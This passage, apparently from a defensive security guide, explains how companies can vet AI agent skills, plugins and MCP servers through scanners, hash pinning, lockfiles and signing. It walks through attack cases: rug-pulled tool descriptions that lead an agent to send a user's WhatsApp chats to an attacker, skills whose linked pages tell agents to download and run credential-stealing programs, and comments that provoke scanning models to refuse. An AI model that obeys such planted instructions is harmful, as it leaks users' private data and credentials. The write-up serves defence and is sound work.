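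Pattern matching looks for known warning signs, such as a command that downloads a program and immediately runs it. Li, Ying and colleagues timed three set-ups of this kind at 2 to 8 seconds per skill. The results are repeatable and easy to explain. But a pattern matcher can't determine whether a task justifies a command, and it misses attacks written in ordinary words. In a laboratory test by Etteib and colleagues, a strict set of patterns raised no false alarms and caught 19% of the malicious skills.

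A language model can instead read the skill as a human reviewer would. VirusTotal (2026) uses Gemini 3 Flash to read SKILL.md and the files it refers to, and to summarise what the skill does rather than how it is described. The model-based scanners that Li, Ying and colleagues timed took about 15 to 51 seconds per skill. Etteib and colleagues estimate that a model could read all 134,934 skills in their collection for about $76. They spent about $34 by first having a small model pick out the passages most likely to influence an agent.

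However, the model reads text that its adversary wrote. WeLiveSecurity's *GuardBreaker* describes code comments that disrupt the analysis by provoking the scanning model to refuse. A refusal should therefore count as a failed review. A model can also miss a few malicious lines among pages of harmless ones. Of the 82 disguised malicious skills that Etteib and colleagues confirmed, the model flagged 37 when it read each skill in full and 68 when it read only the selected passages. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the second method, because that method had found many of the 82 skills in the first place.

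A company may not want to send a skill containing its own code or settings to an outside model. *SKILLLITE* instead reviews skills with small models that run on local machines. Fixed rules first collect the suspicious behaviour, then one model identifies the skill's purpose and another checks whether that purpose explains the behaviour. Its F1 score, which combines the share of malicious skills caught with the share of alerts that are right, was 0.905 out of 1 on a mostly artificial collection and 0.807 on skills that real attackers had published.

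Run-time observation, the third kind, automates sandbox testing. SkillSentry took 52 to 119 seconds per skill, depending on the collection, and its models used nearly 190,000 input tokens per skill for the slowest collection. That is practical for a company that approves a few skills a week.

A company should check what any scanner it buys covers. Anthropic offers its business customers one that blocks any skill that fails the scan. It checks skills that staff upload or edit after the scanner is turned on, but not skills already in use, skills uploaded through the API, or skills belonging to organisations with certain data-protection settings.

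### How 12 scanner set-ups performed on MalSkillBench

MalSkillBench, by Guo and colleagues, is the broadest comparison of scanners. It tested nine tools in 12 configurations on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones. Only 703 of the malicious skills came from real attackers. A language model wrote another 3,214 to cover kinds of attack that are rare in the wild, and the researchers included each one only after running it with an agent and confirming its harmful behaviour. The remaining 27 came from the scanners' own test files.

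These are seven of the 12 results:

| Scanner | Method | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged, out of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner (full) | Patterns and a language model | 98.4% | 937 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner (with model) | Patterns and a language model | 92.7% | 1,465 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | Language model | 86.6% | 620 |
| SkillScan-Security | Patterns | 84.0% | 2,542 |
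| Cisco Skill Scanner (static) | Patterns | 35.6% | 384 |
| Snyk Agent Scan | Patterns | 28.7% | 82 |
| VirusTotal | Many antivirus engines | 21.6% | 4 |

No scanner both caught attacks reliably and avoided false alarms. Those that used a language model caught most of the attacks but also flagged hundreds of harmless skills, because a legitimate skill may also install a program or ask for an access key. The scanners that flagged the fewest skills were usually right about them, but they missed more than two thirds of the attacks.

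VirusTotal's low count of four false alarms makes it look more accurate than it is, because the harmless skills were among the most downloaded on ClawHub and had already passed the marketplace's screening, which includes VirusTotal.

In the paper's detailed results, Sentry's scanner caught 98.4% of all the malicious skills, 99.8% of the code injections (harmful code in a skill's files) and 97.6% of the prompt injections (harmful instructions in its prose). The abstract contradicts these results, giving 98.4% as the best result on code injection and adding that the same scanner's detection rate collapses on prompt injection. The rates that dropped sharply were those of other scanners. AI-Infra-Guard fell from 99.2% on code injection to 74.8% on prompt injection, and Cisco's static scanner fell from 46.9% to 18.7%. AI-Infra-Guard and Cisco's model-based scanner each caught only about a third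 of the skills that make an agent slip biased or false content into its answers.

The ranking also depends heavily on the test collection. When Guo and colleagues scored only the 703 skills from real attackers, VirusTotal's result rose from 21.6% to 87.9%, among the best of the scanners. Most of those skills deliver malware, and VirusTotal caught 99.3% of them, but it caught only three of the 33 that steal credentials. If a scanner is said to catch nearly all real attacks, a buyer should ask how many kinds of attack that covers.

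Tools made for related problems did worse. Guo and colleagues tested five scanners for ordinary software packages and six defences against prompt injection. Attention Tracker, one of the defences, caught every malicious skill by flagging all 7,944 skills in the test, and another, DataSentinel, flagged 3,979 of the 4,000 harmless ones. GuardDog, a package scanner, raised only 49 false alarms but caught 15.4% of the attacks. Pairing tools from the two groups didn't help. When an alert from either tool was enough, the pairs with the highest catch rates flagged most harmless skills. Requiring an alert from both reduced false alarms, but some pairs then caught 5% of the attacks or fewer. Package scanners examine a skill's code and prompt-injection defences examine its instructions, so neither can check whether the two match.

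A scanner that scores well on a benchmark may still miss malicious skills that an attacker has rewritten to avoid detection. In tests by Li, Ying and colleagues, one version of Skill Vetter caught 98.7% of the malicious skills in MalSkillBench and flagged under 4% of the harmless ones, a better balance than any scanner in the table. But it caught only 0% to 22% of the malicious skills in four sets that had been disguised. SkillSentry caught 76% to 100% because it checks what a skill does when it runs, which the disguises left unchanged. SkillSentry's own developers ran this comparison, though its advantage is what one would expect from the method.

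### Why most alerts are false

Even a good scanner will mostly raise false alarms if malicious skills are rare. The census by Liu and colleagues covered 98,380 skills, of which 157 were confirmed as malicious. A scanner that catches 90% of malicious skills and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones would flag about 141 of the malicious skills (0.90 × 157) and about 4,911 of the others (0.05 × 98,223). Its precision, the share of alerts that are right, would be 141 out of 5,052, or under 3%.

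The 90% and the 5% are assumptions. The table repeats the sum with a much lower rate of false alarms, and with rates that two scanners achieved on MalSkillBench:

| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged | True alerts | False alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed | 90% | 5% | 141 | 4,911 | 2.8% |
| Assumed, fewer false alarms | 90% | 0.1% | 141 | 98 | 59% |
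| Sentry Skill Scanner (full) | 98.4% | 23.4% | 154 | 23,009 | 0.7% |
| SkillSentry | 94.7% | 2.3% | 149 | 2,289 | 6.1% |

Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.1% raises precision about twentyfold, while catching 100% of attacks instead of 90% would barely change it. The count of 157 is a lower bound, since the researchers missed some malicious skills. But even if the true number were ten times higher, the first scanner's precision would be only about 23%.

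Something similar happened in the census itself, where Liu and colleagues confirmed only 3.7% of their suspicious candidates as malicious.

### Acting on the result

Reviewing those 5,052 alerts at ten minutes each would take a marketplace about 840 hours. It has to filter in stages, with a quick scan first, then a sandbox run, and human review only for what remains.

The analyst is in a much easier position because she is considering one plugin, and if a scanner wrongly flags it, she may lose only the time it takes to find another. She can therefore use a sensitive scanner and reject whatever it flags, provided there is an alternative. If there isn't one, the reviewer should check whether a weekly sales report needs the flagged lines. *Beyond Maliciousness* has a sensible rule for disagreements: a new finding can usually raise a skill's risk rating automatically, but only a person can lower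 it.

A clean result also lowers the chance that a skill is malicious, from about one in 630 to one in 5,900 with the assumed 90% detection rate and 5% false-positive rate. That drop depends on the detection rate, but an attacker can run the same scanner before publishing and rewrite the skill until it passes. A clean result is almost no evidence that such a skill is safe. Anthropic tells its customers that scanning does not replace the manual checklist.

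Skills that are harmless separately can do harm together, and Etteib and colleagues acknowledge that scanning each skill alone does not rule this out. The reviewer should therefore compare the new item with the inventory of what the agent already loads, and look for pairs in which one item reads private data and another can send it out. The reviewer should also run the sandbox test twice, once with only the new item installed, to see what that item causes, and once with the agent's usual skills and servers, which may reveal what the combination does.

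In the analyst's case, the review can cover the skill, the chart script, the style guide and the two tool descriptions as they stood that day, but not the program on the developer's server, which outsiders can't read. If the company won't trust a stranger with its sales figures, it should reject the plugin or ask the developer for a version of the server it can inspect and run itself.

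## Fixing the reviewed version and catching later changes

The analyst reviewed her plugin once, but her agent will use it every Monday, and the developer can change parts of it after the review. In a *rug pull*, a publisher (or someone who has taken over the publisher's account) waits until people have approved a harmless item and then makes it malicious.

An item can change in that gap in four ways. The server can send a different tool description, or keep the description and run different code. A web page that the item refers to can change. Or the client can automatically install a new version of the whole package. The usual safeguard is *pinning*, which means recording exactly what somebody reviewed and accepting nothing else, but it doesn't protect against changes to parts that weren't recorded.

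### A description that changes after approval

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrates a rug pull on Cursor. The researchers connected the editor to a trusted server for reading and sending WhatsApp messages, and to a server of their own that offered a fact of the day. The attack then went as follows:

1. On the first launch, the researchers' server described its tool truthfully, and the user approved it.
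2. On the second launch, the server sent a new description for the same tool. Cursor gave it to the model without asking the user again.
3. The new description told the model to send WhatsApp messages to a different number and to include the user's earlier chats.
4. When the user next sent a message, the agent used the trusted WhatsApp tool to send the chat history to the attacker.

Cursor did ask the user to approve the message, but the dialog showed the recipient only as a phone number and placed the stolen text so far to the right of a short greeting that the user had to scroll to see it. The agent never called the fact-of-the-day tool, so isolating the malicious server from the rest of the computer would not have helped. The server could also have sent the new description only at certain times or to certain users, so the analyst would learn little about what her own agent had received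 by checking a colleague's clean copy.

This was a laboratory attack. PolicyLayer's *MCP rug pull*, a reference page from a company that sells controls for agents, found no confirmed victim of a changed tool definition as of April 2026. But such attacks may go unnoticed, since few people keep a copy of the descriptions they approved.

A related flaw in Cursor involved the settings that start a server on the user's machine. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) explain in *CVE-2025-54136* that Cursor tied the user's approval to the name of an entry in the settings file and ignored the entry's contents. Someone who could edit a shared project could add a harmless entry, wait for a colleague to approve it, and then replace its command. Cursor would run the new command whenever the colleague opened the project.

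The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025) rates the flaw 7.2 out of 10 for severity. Cursor fixed it in version 1.3, 13 days after the researchers reported it, and Tenable says nobody had exploited it before it became public. Cursor now asks for approval again after any change to an entry, even an added space.

### New code behind the same description

The npm package postmark-mcp lets agents send email through Postmark, a commercial email service. Koi found that its first 15 versions did only what they were supposed to do. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that blind-copied every email to the developer's server. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates that version to 17 September 2025, and OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of vulnerable and malicious packages, lists it too.

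According to Koi, nothing else changed, so reviewing the tool's description again would have revealed nothing. Approving each call would not have exposed the change either, because the server added the extra recipient after the agent had written the call. The agent asked the tool to send an email, and the tool confirmed that it had.

The package was also an imitation. Postmark says it had no involvement and had not published its own MCP server on npm. Koi believes the developer copied the code from Postmark's public repository and added the malicious line.

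The number of victims is unknown. Koi guessed that 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day were going to the developer. It assumed that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, each by a separate organisation sending 10 to 50 emails a day. But ThaiCERT puts total downloads at just over 1,643 before the package disappeared from npm, which is hard to reconcile with 1,500 a week, and some of those must have been of the harmless versions. Koi describes all users as compromised, although anyone who had pinned an earlier version would not have received the added line.

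The analyst's server is remote, so its developer could make the same change without releasing a new version at all.

### A linked page that changes

In June 2026, the security company AIR reported an experiment with a skill for building promotional web pages in Stitch, Google's design tool. The skill told the agent to follow the documentation on a website that had "stitch" in its name but belonged to AIR, and contained no installation commands itself. According to The Hacker News (2026), the link first led to Google's genuine documentation, and every scanner AIR tried passed the skill. After people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with one that told agents to download and run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR, so that AIR could count the agents it had reached.

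Hoppe (2026) examines the skill's text in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*. The skill's instructions were to treat the documentation as the "ground truth", install the software if it was missing, and not bother the user with technicalities. An honest author could give the same instructions for a new and fast-changing tool. Only the address was wrong, so a reviewer was most likely to notice the problem by checking who owned each linked site.

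AIR says it reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. Nobody else has confirmed that figure, and AIR was about to launch its own managed marketplace. Outsiders could confirm how the attack worked. Hoppe found the pull request that added AIR's skill to a GitHub repository with about 36,000 stars, and the skill was still there on 23 September. Users had given those stars to a collection of 156 skills, and AIR's new skill benefited from all of them. AIR then advertised the skill on Instagram to marketers and designers.

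A hash of the skill's files would have matched throughout, because AIR changed only the page.

### Updates that arrive automatically

Some clients update plugins without asking, and a client may fetch the newest version of a package if its settings file doesn't specify one. This is convenient, but it lets a publisher replace an item that many people already use.

Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* traces how an attacker prepared such a replacement in July 2026. The attacker copied the skills of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and published them under a similar name:

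- **2 July:** The attacker created a GitHub organisation that imitated Paperclip's and copied the whole project into it.
- **5 July:** The skills appeared on skills.sh, Vercel's public registry, as exact copies of the originals. One already showed 2,264 installs.
- **6 July:** The attacker added malicious code elsewhere in the project but left the skills' own documents alone.
- **11 July:** The attacker added a setup guide in seven places. It told agents to download and run a program that stole passwords and access keys. The same day, the skills were eighth on the registry's trending list.
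- **2 August:** Vercel and GitHub removed the skills and repositories, within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity Labs.

The main skill files still described legitimate work. An agent opened the setup guide only when it needed to install or start Paperclip, so a reviewer who read only the first file of each skill would have missed the attack. By August the registry showed more than 1.7 million installs across the family of skills, a total that can count the same person repeatedly. Zenity Labs does not know how many people the attacker robbed.

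Zenity Labs also does not report that skills installed before 11 July updated themselves. A copied folder normally stays unchanged until someone updates it. The attack was dangerous for people who updated, and for new users who trusted a download count that had begun to grow while the skills were clean. With automatic updates, earlier users would have received the malicious guide without doing anything.

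An item's original author may have no part in a rug pull. AIR's *Plugin4Shell* refers to earlier research on the hijacking of 925 in-use skills by taking over their repositories. AIR's own count of affected agents is 134,000.

### How to pin an item

Pinning relies on cryptographic hashes. A hash function turns any amount of data into a short fingerprint, which is 64 characters long for the common SHA-256 method. Changing a single byte produces a completely different hash, and SHA-256 is designed so that nobody can find other data with the same one. A file that lists the approved versions and their hashes is called a lockfile. Package managers have used lockfiles for years, and the same method works for agents:

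1. Collect everything that can affect the agent.
2. Write it in a fixed form, so that the same content always gives the same hash.
3. Store the hashes together with a copy of the reviewed text.
4. Compare the hashes each time, before anything reaches the model.
5. If a hash differs, keep the new content out until a person has approved it.

**What to hash.** For MCP tools, PolicyLayer recommends hashing the name, description and input schema of every tool. Hashing the complete definition and any ready-made prompts the server offers is safer, because the model may read those too. For plugins and skills, *Your AI Agent's Plugins Are Not Verified. Seal Fixes That* proposes a lockfile called Seal that contains the SHA-256 hash of every file. Seal also detects added or removed files, which a check of the listed files alone would miss. The lockfile should give the exact version and hash of every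 software package the plugin or skill uses, including those packages' own dependencies. It should also cover the commands and addresses in the server settings, which Cursor failed to check.

A program can hash a file exactly as it is stored, along with its path. Tool definitions need more preparation because they arrive as JSON, a data format in which a server can list the same fields in a different order or with different spacing. Before hashing them, the program therefore sorts the tools and fields by name and uses fixed spacing and a fixed character encoding. It must leave the descriptions unchanged. If it removed invisible characters, an attacker could later use them to add hidden instructions without changing the hash.

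A hash shows that something has changed but not what, so the reviewer also needs the old text for comparison. The lockfile should be kept where neither the publisher nor the agent can write to it. Seal puts it in the project's repository, where colleagues can see any change to it. That works if a second person has to approve changes, since otherwise someone who can edit the plugin can also edit the lockfile to match.

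Invariant Labs' server didn't send its malicious tool description until its second launch, so a check at installation would have passed it. The client should check files each time it loads them and tool definitions each time it receives a list, including when it replaces an expired cached list mid-session. It must then use the copy it has just checked, because the server can send a different list if the client requests it again.

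When a definition's hash no longer matches the recorded one, PolicyLayer advises blocking further calls until someone has approved the change. Blocking calls does not stop tool shadowing, so the client should also leave the changed definition out of the context. If the changed item is a set of local files, the agent can keep using the saved copy. The person deciding should see the old and new text side by side, since a notice that something has changed gives no basis for a decision. The client should never record the new hash without approval.

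Strict checks can interrupt users over harmless changes. A server that puts today's date in a tool description would fail every day, and users would soon learn to click "approve" without reading. An organisation should ask the publisher to move such details into the tool's results, or choose a different tool.

In April 2025, Invariant Labs recommended pinning tools by hash in its first warning about tool poisoning. It later released mcp-scan, a scanner that detects changed descriptions. Clients have been slow to add support for pinning. Seal is a specification that agents would have to adopt, and its developer was still writing a separate program for teams that did not want to wait for that. PolicyLayer's page lists hash checks as a possible future feature of its product.

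Even a perfect lockfile shows only that an item has not changed since someone approved it. PolicyLayer describes servers that behave well for a set number of calls or until a certain date, then activate harmful code that was there from the start. If the reviewer missed that code, the item's hash will still match. A hash also doesn't identify the item's maker, as a signature is meant to.

### Pins for the weekly-report plugin

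Of the four parts in her inventory that can change without a plugin update, the analyst can remove one by saving the style guide in the skill's folder and editing SKILL.md to use the saved copy. Her lockfile would then contain these entries, each with its own hash:

```
file     plugin.json
file     mcp.json
file     skills/weekly-report/SKILL.md
file     skills/weekly-report/style-guide.md
file     skills/weekly-report/scripts/chart.py
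package  charting package, exact version
package  each package that the charting package needs
tool     sales query: complete definition
tool     email: complete definition
```

The next table shows which pin would catch which change. Its last row applies only if the developer lets the company run the server itself.

| Pin | A tool description changes | The server's code changes, but not its descriptions | The style guide changes online | A new version installs automatically |
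|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash of every plugin file | No, the server sends the descriptions | No | The agent keeps using the saved copy | Yes, for the plugin |
| Version and hash of each charting package | No | No | No | Yes, for those packages |
| Hash of each tool definition | Yes | No | No | Only if the new version changes a definition |
| Version and hash of a server the company runs | Yes, if the descriptions are in its code | Yes | No | Yes, for the server |

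With a remote server, nothing detects a change to the code if the descriptions stay the same. The developer could start blind-copying every sales report, as the developer of postmark-mcp did, and all the analyst's hashes would still match. The company can pin the code only if it runs the server itself, and even then the pin would not cover any instructions that the code fetches from elsewhere.

Editing SKILL.md also creates work, because the analyst now has her own version of the skill and somebody has to merge the developer's later improvements into it by hand. This is a small job for a few pages of text.

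### The missing check in Plugin4Shell

Pinning also depends on the client enforcing it. Many plugins come from Git repositories, where each saved state of a project, called a commit, has its own hash. A marketplace can review one commit and record its hash, and clients should then install exactly that commit.

On 17 September 2026, AIR disclosed that the coding agents Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI did not do this reliably. They asked Git for the pinned commit but never checked that they had received it. Git can interpret a name in more than one way, and whoever controlled a plugin's repository could use this to make Git return different code. The agent would install that code and report it as the approved commit. *Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes a one-line fix. After fetching the files, the agent looks up which commit they belong to and stops if it is not the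 pinned one.

An attacker first needs control of the plugin's repository, for instance through a stolen account or a change of owner. The victim doesn't need to make any mistake. Sakis (2026) points out in *Plugin4Shell* that the malicious code arrives without a click if automatic updates are on. AIR argues that marketplaces cannot fully solve the problem, because the faulty step happens inside the agent. Marketplaces could accept only plugins from hosts that forbid the misleading names, but this would exclude hosts that the agents officially support and would not protect Gemini CLI.

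Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared AIR's account with the vendors' own pages on 27 September:

| Agent | Status on 27 September 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179, released on 16 June | Anthropic confirmed the fix to AIR, but the release notes do not mention it |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0 | OpenAI's list of changes includes the new check, and AIR verified it on 12 August |
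| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported | Digital Matters found no such check in the list of changes |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned | Google is retiring it and moved consumer users to Antigravity CLI in June |

AIR has a commercial interest in the flaw because it sells a marketplace and a filter for agent add-ons, and it says in its post that customers who used them were safe. But OpenAI's public description of its fix is good evidence that the flaw was real. AIR also calls Plugin4Shell the first supply-chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem, overlooking the Cursor flaw from the year before.

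Users of Claude Code and Codex should run the fixed versions or later ones. Anthropic's *Week 23 · June 1–5, 2026* (2026) introduces a setting that lets companies require an approved range of Claude Code versions, so IT departments need not rely on each employee to update. Where there is no fix, a company can copy approved plugins into a repository that only its own staff can change, and let agents install only from there. Hashing every file after installation would also have exposed the substitution, because it checks the files that arrived rather than what the agent requested.

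Similar problems affect other software. The Hacker News' *Hackers Found a Way Around GitHub SHA Pinning* (2026) reports that attackers have used weaknesses in commit pinning to disguise malicious changes in GitHub Actions, a service that runs developers' automated tasks.

### Keeping pinned items up to date

Pinning a version blocks security fixes as well as malicious updates. OSV's *CVE-2026-46555* describes a WhatsApp MCP server that, before version 0.2.1, accepted requests from any program running under the same user account. Such a program could send messages from the user's WhatsApp account and read the user's private files. Someone who had reviewed and pinned an earlier version would still have the flaw. Many skills on ClawHub also rely on package versions with known vulnerabilities.

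A pinned item therefore needs regular checks even when nobody has touched it. In *Making pinned GitHub Actions an enforceable rule*, Clermont (2026) describes a set-up that would also suit plugins. One program rejects any new component that has no pin. It also runs every Monday, because someone may discover a flaw in a component that has been in use for months. Clermont warns that the pinning tool may select a slightly newer version, so a reviewer who uses one should confirm that it has pinned the version they read.

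When an update arrives, the reviewer compares it with the approved version. This is usually much quicker than the original review, and it makes small additions easy to see. The malicious line in postmark-mcp was on line 231 of its file, where a reader could miss it, but a comparison with the previous version would have shown it as a change. The reviewer should compare the packages that people install, not just the public source code. The attacker behind the Paperclip clones also published a Python package whose source code on GitHub looked harmless, but the package itself came from a different file that the attacker had uploaded by hand.

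Some organisations also wait a week or two before accepting any new version, in the hope that somebody else will discover an attack first. The cases in this section suggest how well that might work:

| Malicious release | Time until someone reported or removed it | Would a 7-day wait have been enough? | Would a 14-day wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker's two Python packages | Less than two hours each | Yes | Yes |
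| postmark-mcp 1.0.16 | 8 days | No | Yes |
| Cloned Paperclip skills | 22 days | No | No |

The eight days run to 25 September 2025, the date that Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* gives for Koi's report. Four releases are far too few to determine the best waiting time. Researchers were already scanning new Python packages and caught both of the attacker's almost at once, but the same attacker's skills remained on a public trending list for most of a month. A waiting period works only if other people install the new version early and examine it, so it offers little protection for a plugin with a handful of users.

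When a new version repairs a serious flaw, waiting to install it leaves the organisation exposed. It can make an exception if a public advisory describes the flaw and names the version that fixes it. Somebody should still read the changes, because an attacker could label a malicious release as an urgent security fix.

It is usually safer to install updates to the agent's own client promptly, if they come from an established vendor, and to hold third-party skills, plugins and servers at their reviewed versions. The fixes for both the Cursor flaw and Plugin4Shell came in new versions of the client, and they did not appear in Cursor's or Claude Code's release notes. An IT department that waited for a notice marked "security" would have kept the vulnerable versions.

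## Checking who published an item: signing and provenance

A pinned hash shows the analyst that her plugin is the one her company reviewed, but not who made it. When an update arrives, she needs to know who made it, because the original developer may no longer control the publishing account. Software registries have several ways to verify a publisher, but few of these methods cover skills and tool descriptions yet, and none can prove that a set of instructions is harmless.

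### What each kind of proof establishes

A hash by itself proves only that two copies are the same. If the developer's website hosts the plugin and its hash, an attacker who breaks into the site can replace both.

To use digital signatures, the developer creates two linked keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the other. A program then computes the plugin's hash and uses the private key to turn that hash into a signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the plugin. Changing a single byte of the plugin invalidates the signature, and nobody can feasibly make a valid one without the private key. A valid signature therefore proves that someone who had the private key signed exactly these bytes.

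The analyst still has to know whose key it is. She can get the public key from a source she trusts or rely on a certificate, in which an outside authority vouches that a key belongs to a certain domain, email address or account. She also has to know whether the version is current, because an old version with a known flaw still has a valid signature. The Update Framework, a widely used design for update systems, has the repository regularly sign a short-lived list of current versions to address this.

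A transparency log is a public list that only grows. Its operator hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash, the root, covers everything. The operator can prove that a log of a million entries contains a particular signature by supplying only about 20 hashes, from which anyone can recompute the root. A similar proof shows that today's log still contains all of yesterday's entries. People who compare roots will notice if the operator deletes an entry or shows them different logs. A log can't stop a thief from signing with a stolen key, but it makes the signature public, so the key's owner can discover the theft if somebody monitors the log.

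A build attestation is a statement signed by the service that built a package from source code. It lists the package's hash, the repository and commit it came from, and the build instructions. The attacker who cloned Paperclip's skills could not have obtained an attestation linking the hand-uploaded Python package to its harmless-looking source on GitHub.

None of these proofs covers what the plugin does. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026) tested signed MCP tools that did their advertised jobs while hidden code leaked data. In the paper's main example, a tool that reads text from scanned documents keeps a salary sheet from an earlier call. When the agent later submits an invoice, the tool sends both to an online service that should see only invoices.

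When the only defences were a valid signature and a pinned publisher key, three of the four malicious tools leaked data in all three trials. The fourth sent nothing in that set-up even without defences. Three trials per tool is very few, but there was little doubt about the outcome, because a signature covers the whole file, including hidden code. It would also cover an instruction in SKILL.md telling the agent to blind-copy an attacker.

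This has happened outside the laboratory too. In 2024 an engineer discovered a backdoor in releases of XZ Utils, a compression library found on most Linux systems. One of the project's maintainers had signed those releases.

Signatures are still useful because they reduce the number of people who can attack the analyst. If her client accepts only plugins signed with the developer's key, a corrupted marketplace or a stranger with a similar name can no longer send her a different plugin. She relies instead on the developer to be honest and to protect the key.

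### From the developer's repository to the analyst's laptop

The weekly-report plugin passes through several hands on its way to the analyst, and somebody could sign it at almost every step:

| Step | What somebody can sign | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer saves a change | The commit, with the developer's key | GitHub, which labels it "Verified" |
| A build service packages the plugin | An attestation linking the package to a commit | The marketplace or the client |
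| The marketplace lists the plugin | The listing, with the hash of the approved commit | The client |
| The chart script installs its Python package | An attestation for that package | The package installer, if someone has set it up to do so |
| The client connects to the remote server | The certificate for the server's domain | The client, automatically |
| The server sends its tool descriptions | Nothing, under MCP itself | Nobody |

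The certificate check, which every browser also makes when it opens a secure website, is the only one of these checks that the analyst can rely on happening without any effort from her or her IT department. It proves that her client has reached the domain named in mcp.json, but not who owns the domain or what program the server runs.

An attestation also means less for a skill than for ordinary software. A text-only skill doesn't need to be built, so the attestation would only record that a service copied the folder from a particular commit. That record is still useful if people have read and discussed the commit in public.

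A remote server is harder to check because the analyst can't compare the program it runs with any published source. This limits even an elaborate scheme like the one in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026), which proposes giving each agent a certificate containing one SHA-256 hash of a list of all its tools. The list gives each tool's identifier, version, content hash and permissions. The agent keeps its access only while the hash of its current tool list matches the one in the certificate, so it loses access if a tool is added or changed.

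For an open-source tool, the content hash covers the source code. For a closed-source tool, it covers only the public description, meaning the name, version and input format, so the scheme, like the analyst's own pins, can't detect a change to the code behind an unchanged description. Some processors can produce a signed statement of the program they are running, which would reveal such a change, but the developer would have to rent such a machine and the analyst's client would have to check the statement.

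### What publishers and companies can use now

The official MCP registry, which opened as a preview in September 2025, checks publishers' names. Only someone logged in to GitHub as a given user can publish a server whose name begins with "io.github." and that username. To use a name based on a web domain, a publisher puts a public key in the domain's DNS records or at a fixed address on its website, then signs the login request with the matching private key. The registry also checks that the publisher controls the underlying package. An npm package, for example, must contain the server's registry name in its package.json file.

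These checks make it much harder to list a server under someone else's name. They do not test whether the server is safe. The registry leaves that testing to package registries and to the catalogues that reuse its data. The checks also protect only people who look up a server in the registry. The analyst's client takes the server's address from mcp.json and does not need to consult the registry.

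For software packages, the most developed system is Sigstore, a free public signing service. It spares authors from guarding a key for years:

1. The author's build service proves to Sigstore which repository it is working for, using a short-lived token from a platform such as GitHub.
2. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a newly made key to that repository. The certificate lasts about ten minutes.
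3. The build service signs the package and records the signature in Sigstore's transparency log.
4. The service throws the private key away.
5. A user's software later checks the signature, the certificate and the log entry, and compares the identity in the certificate with the one it expected.

Users can easily forget to check that an item's signer is the one they expect. Anyone, including an attacker, can get a Sigstore certificate, so a valid signature protects users only if their software checks it against the repository or person that should have made it.

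Two further standards describe what the build service signs. An in-toto attestation identifies a file by its hash and attaches a claim about it. The project's owner can also sign a plan that lists every step in the process and who may sign for each. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades the build. Level 1 requires a record of the build, and Level 2 requires a hosted build service to sign that record. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and keep its signing key out of reach of the code it is building.

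Both npm and PyPI, the main registry for Python, already accept attestations of this kind, so the maintainers of the analyst's charting package can provide one, and so can anyone who publishes an MCP server as a package. GitHub can also attest to any file that its build service produces, including a ZIP archive of a skill. Skills lack a shared way for registries to require attestations and for agents to verify them. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) lists such a protocol as future work. It would include Sigstore-style signing, a public log of every skill publication, and attestations that others can confirm by repeating the build.

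Some projects sign their skills with older methods. Apache Magpie, which distributes 70 skills, follows the Apache Software Foundation's rules, which define the official release as a signed archive of the source. At least three members of the committee in charge of a project must approve each release, and those who vote in favour must first download and test it. The signature is therefore more informative than most, because several named people have examined the release.

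However, most users of an agent would find Magpie through a marketplace, and the marketplace entries only point to a tag, a label for one state of the project's Git repository. The project describes these entries as a convenience for discovery and trials. The basic command in its Claude Code instructions follows the project's main branch unless the user names a released version. A user can therefore install the skills without using the signed release, even though the project's release process is exemplary. To get the protection of the signature, a user has to download the archive and check its signature, or use Magpie's separate set-up procedure, which also records a pin and detects later changes.

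Companies can also run their own catalogues. JFrog's *Stop Treating Coding Agent Plugins Like Settings* announces one in the company's Artifactory product, which many businesses already use to store software packages. The catalogue holds signed plugin releases that nobody can alter, controls who may publish and install them, and records which machines downloaded each version. It appears in Claude Code as an ordinary marketplace. For Cursor and Codex, a separate JFrog program downloads the plugin, verifies it and puts it in the right folder, because Cursor's team marketplaces accept only GitHub as a source.

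JFrog is describing its own product, and it lists security scanning as "coming soon". The catalogue still solves a problem for the analyst's IT department, because it lets the company decide once which version everyone gets. Without one, JFrog points out, two engineers following the latest version of the same Git branch can run different code on the same day, and a tag can also be moved to different code.

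### What is still only a proposal

Most plans for signing tool definitions exist as papers, drafts or experimental software. *ETDI* (2025) proposes an "Enhanced Tool Definition Interface" for MCP. It uses OAuth, the protocol by which people let one online service act for them on another with limited permissions:

1. The tool's provider registers the tool with an authorisation server, which issues a signed token containing its identity, version and permissions.
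2. The MCP server sends the token with the tool's definition.
3. The client verifies the signature before it offers the tool to the user.
4. When the user approves the tool, the client stores the version, the permissions and a hash of the definition.
5. If the provider changes any of these, it must issue a new version, and the client asks for approval again.

A policy engine can also refuse an individual call by an approved tool, for example because the request comes at an unusual time. Each check delays the call slightly. *ETDI* acknowledges that somebody would have to audit or certify the clients and servers, because bypassing the engine would defeat the scheme.

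ETDI would have stopped the rug pull that Invariant Labs demonstrated on Cursor, but not postmark-mcp, whose tool definition never changed. The paper also presents ETDI as a defence against tool poisoning, but uses that term to mean impersonation. An attacker who registers under a new name can sign a poisoned description, and it will pass ETDI's verification.

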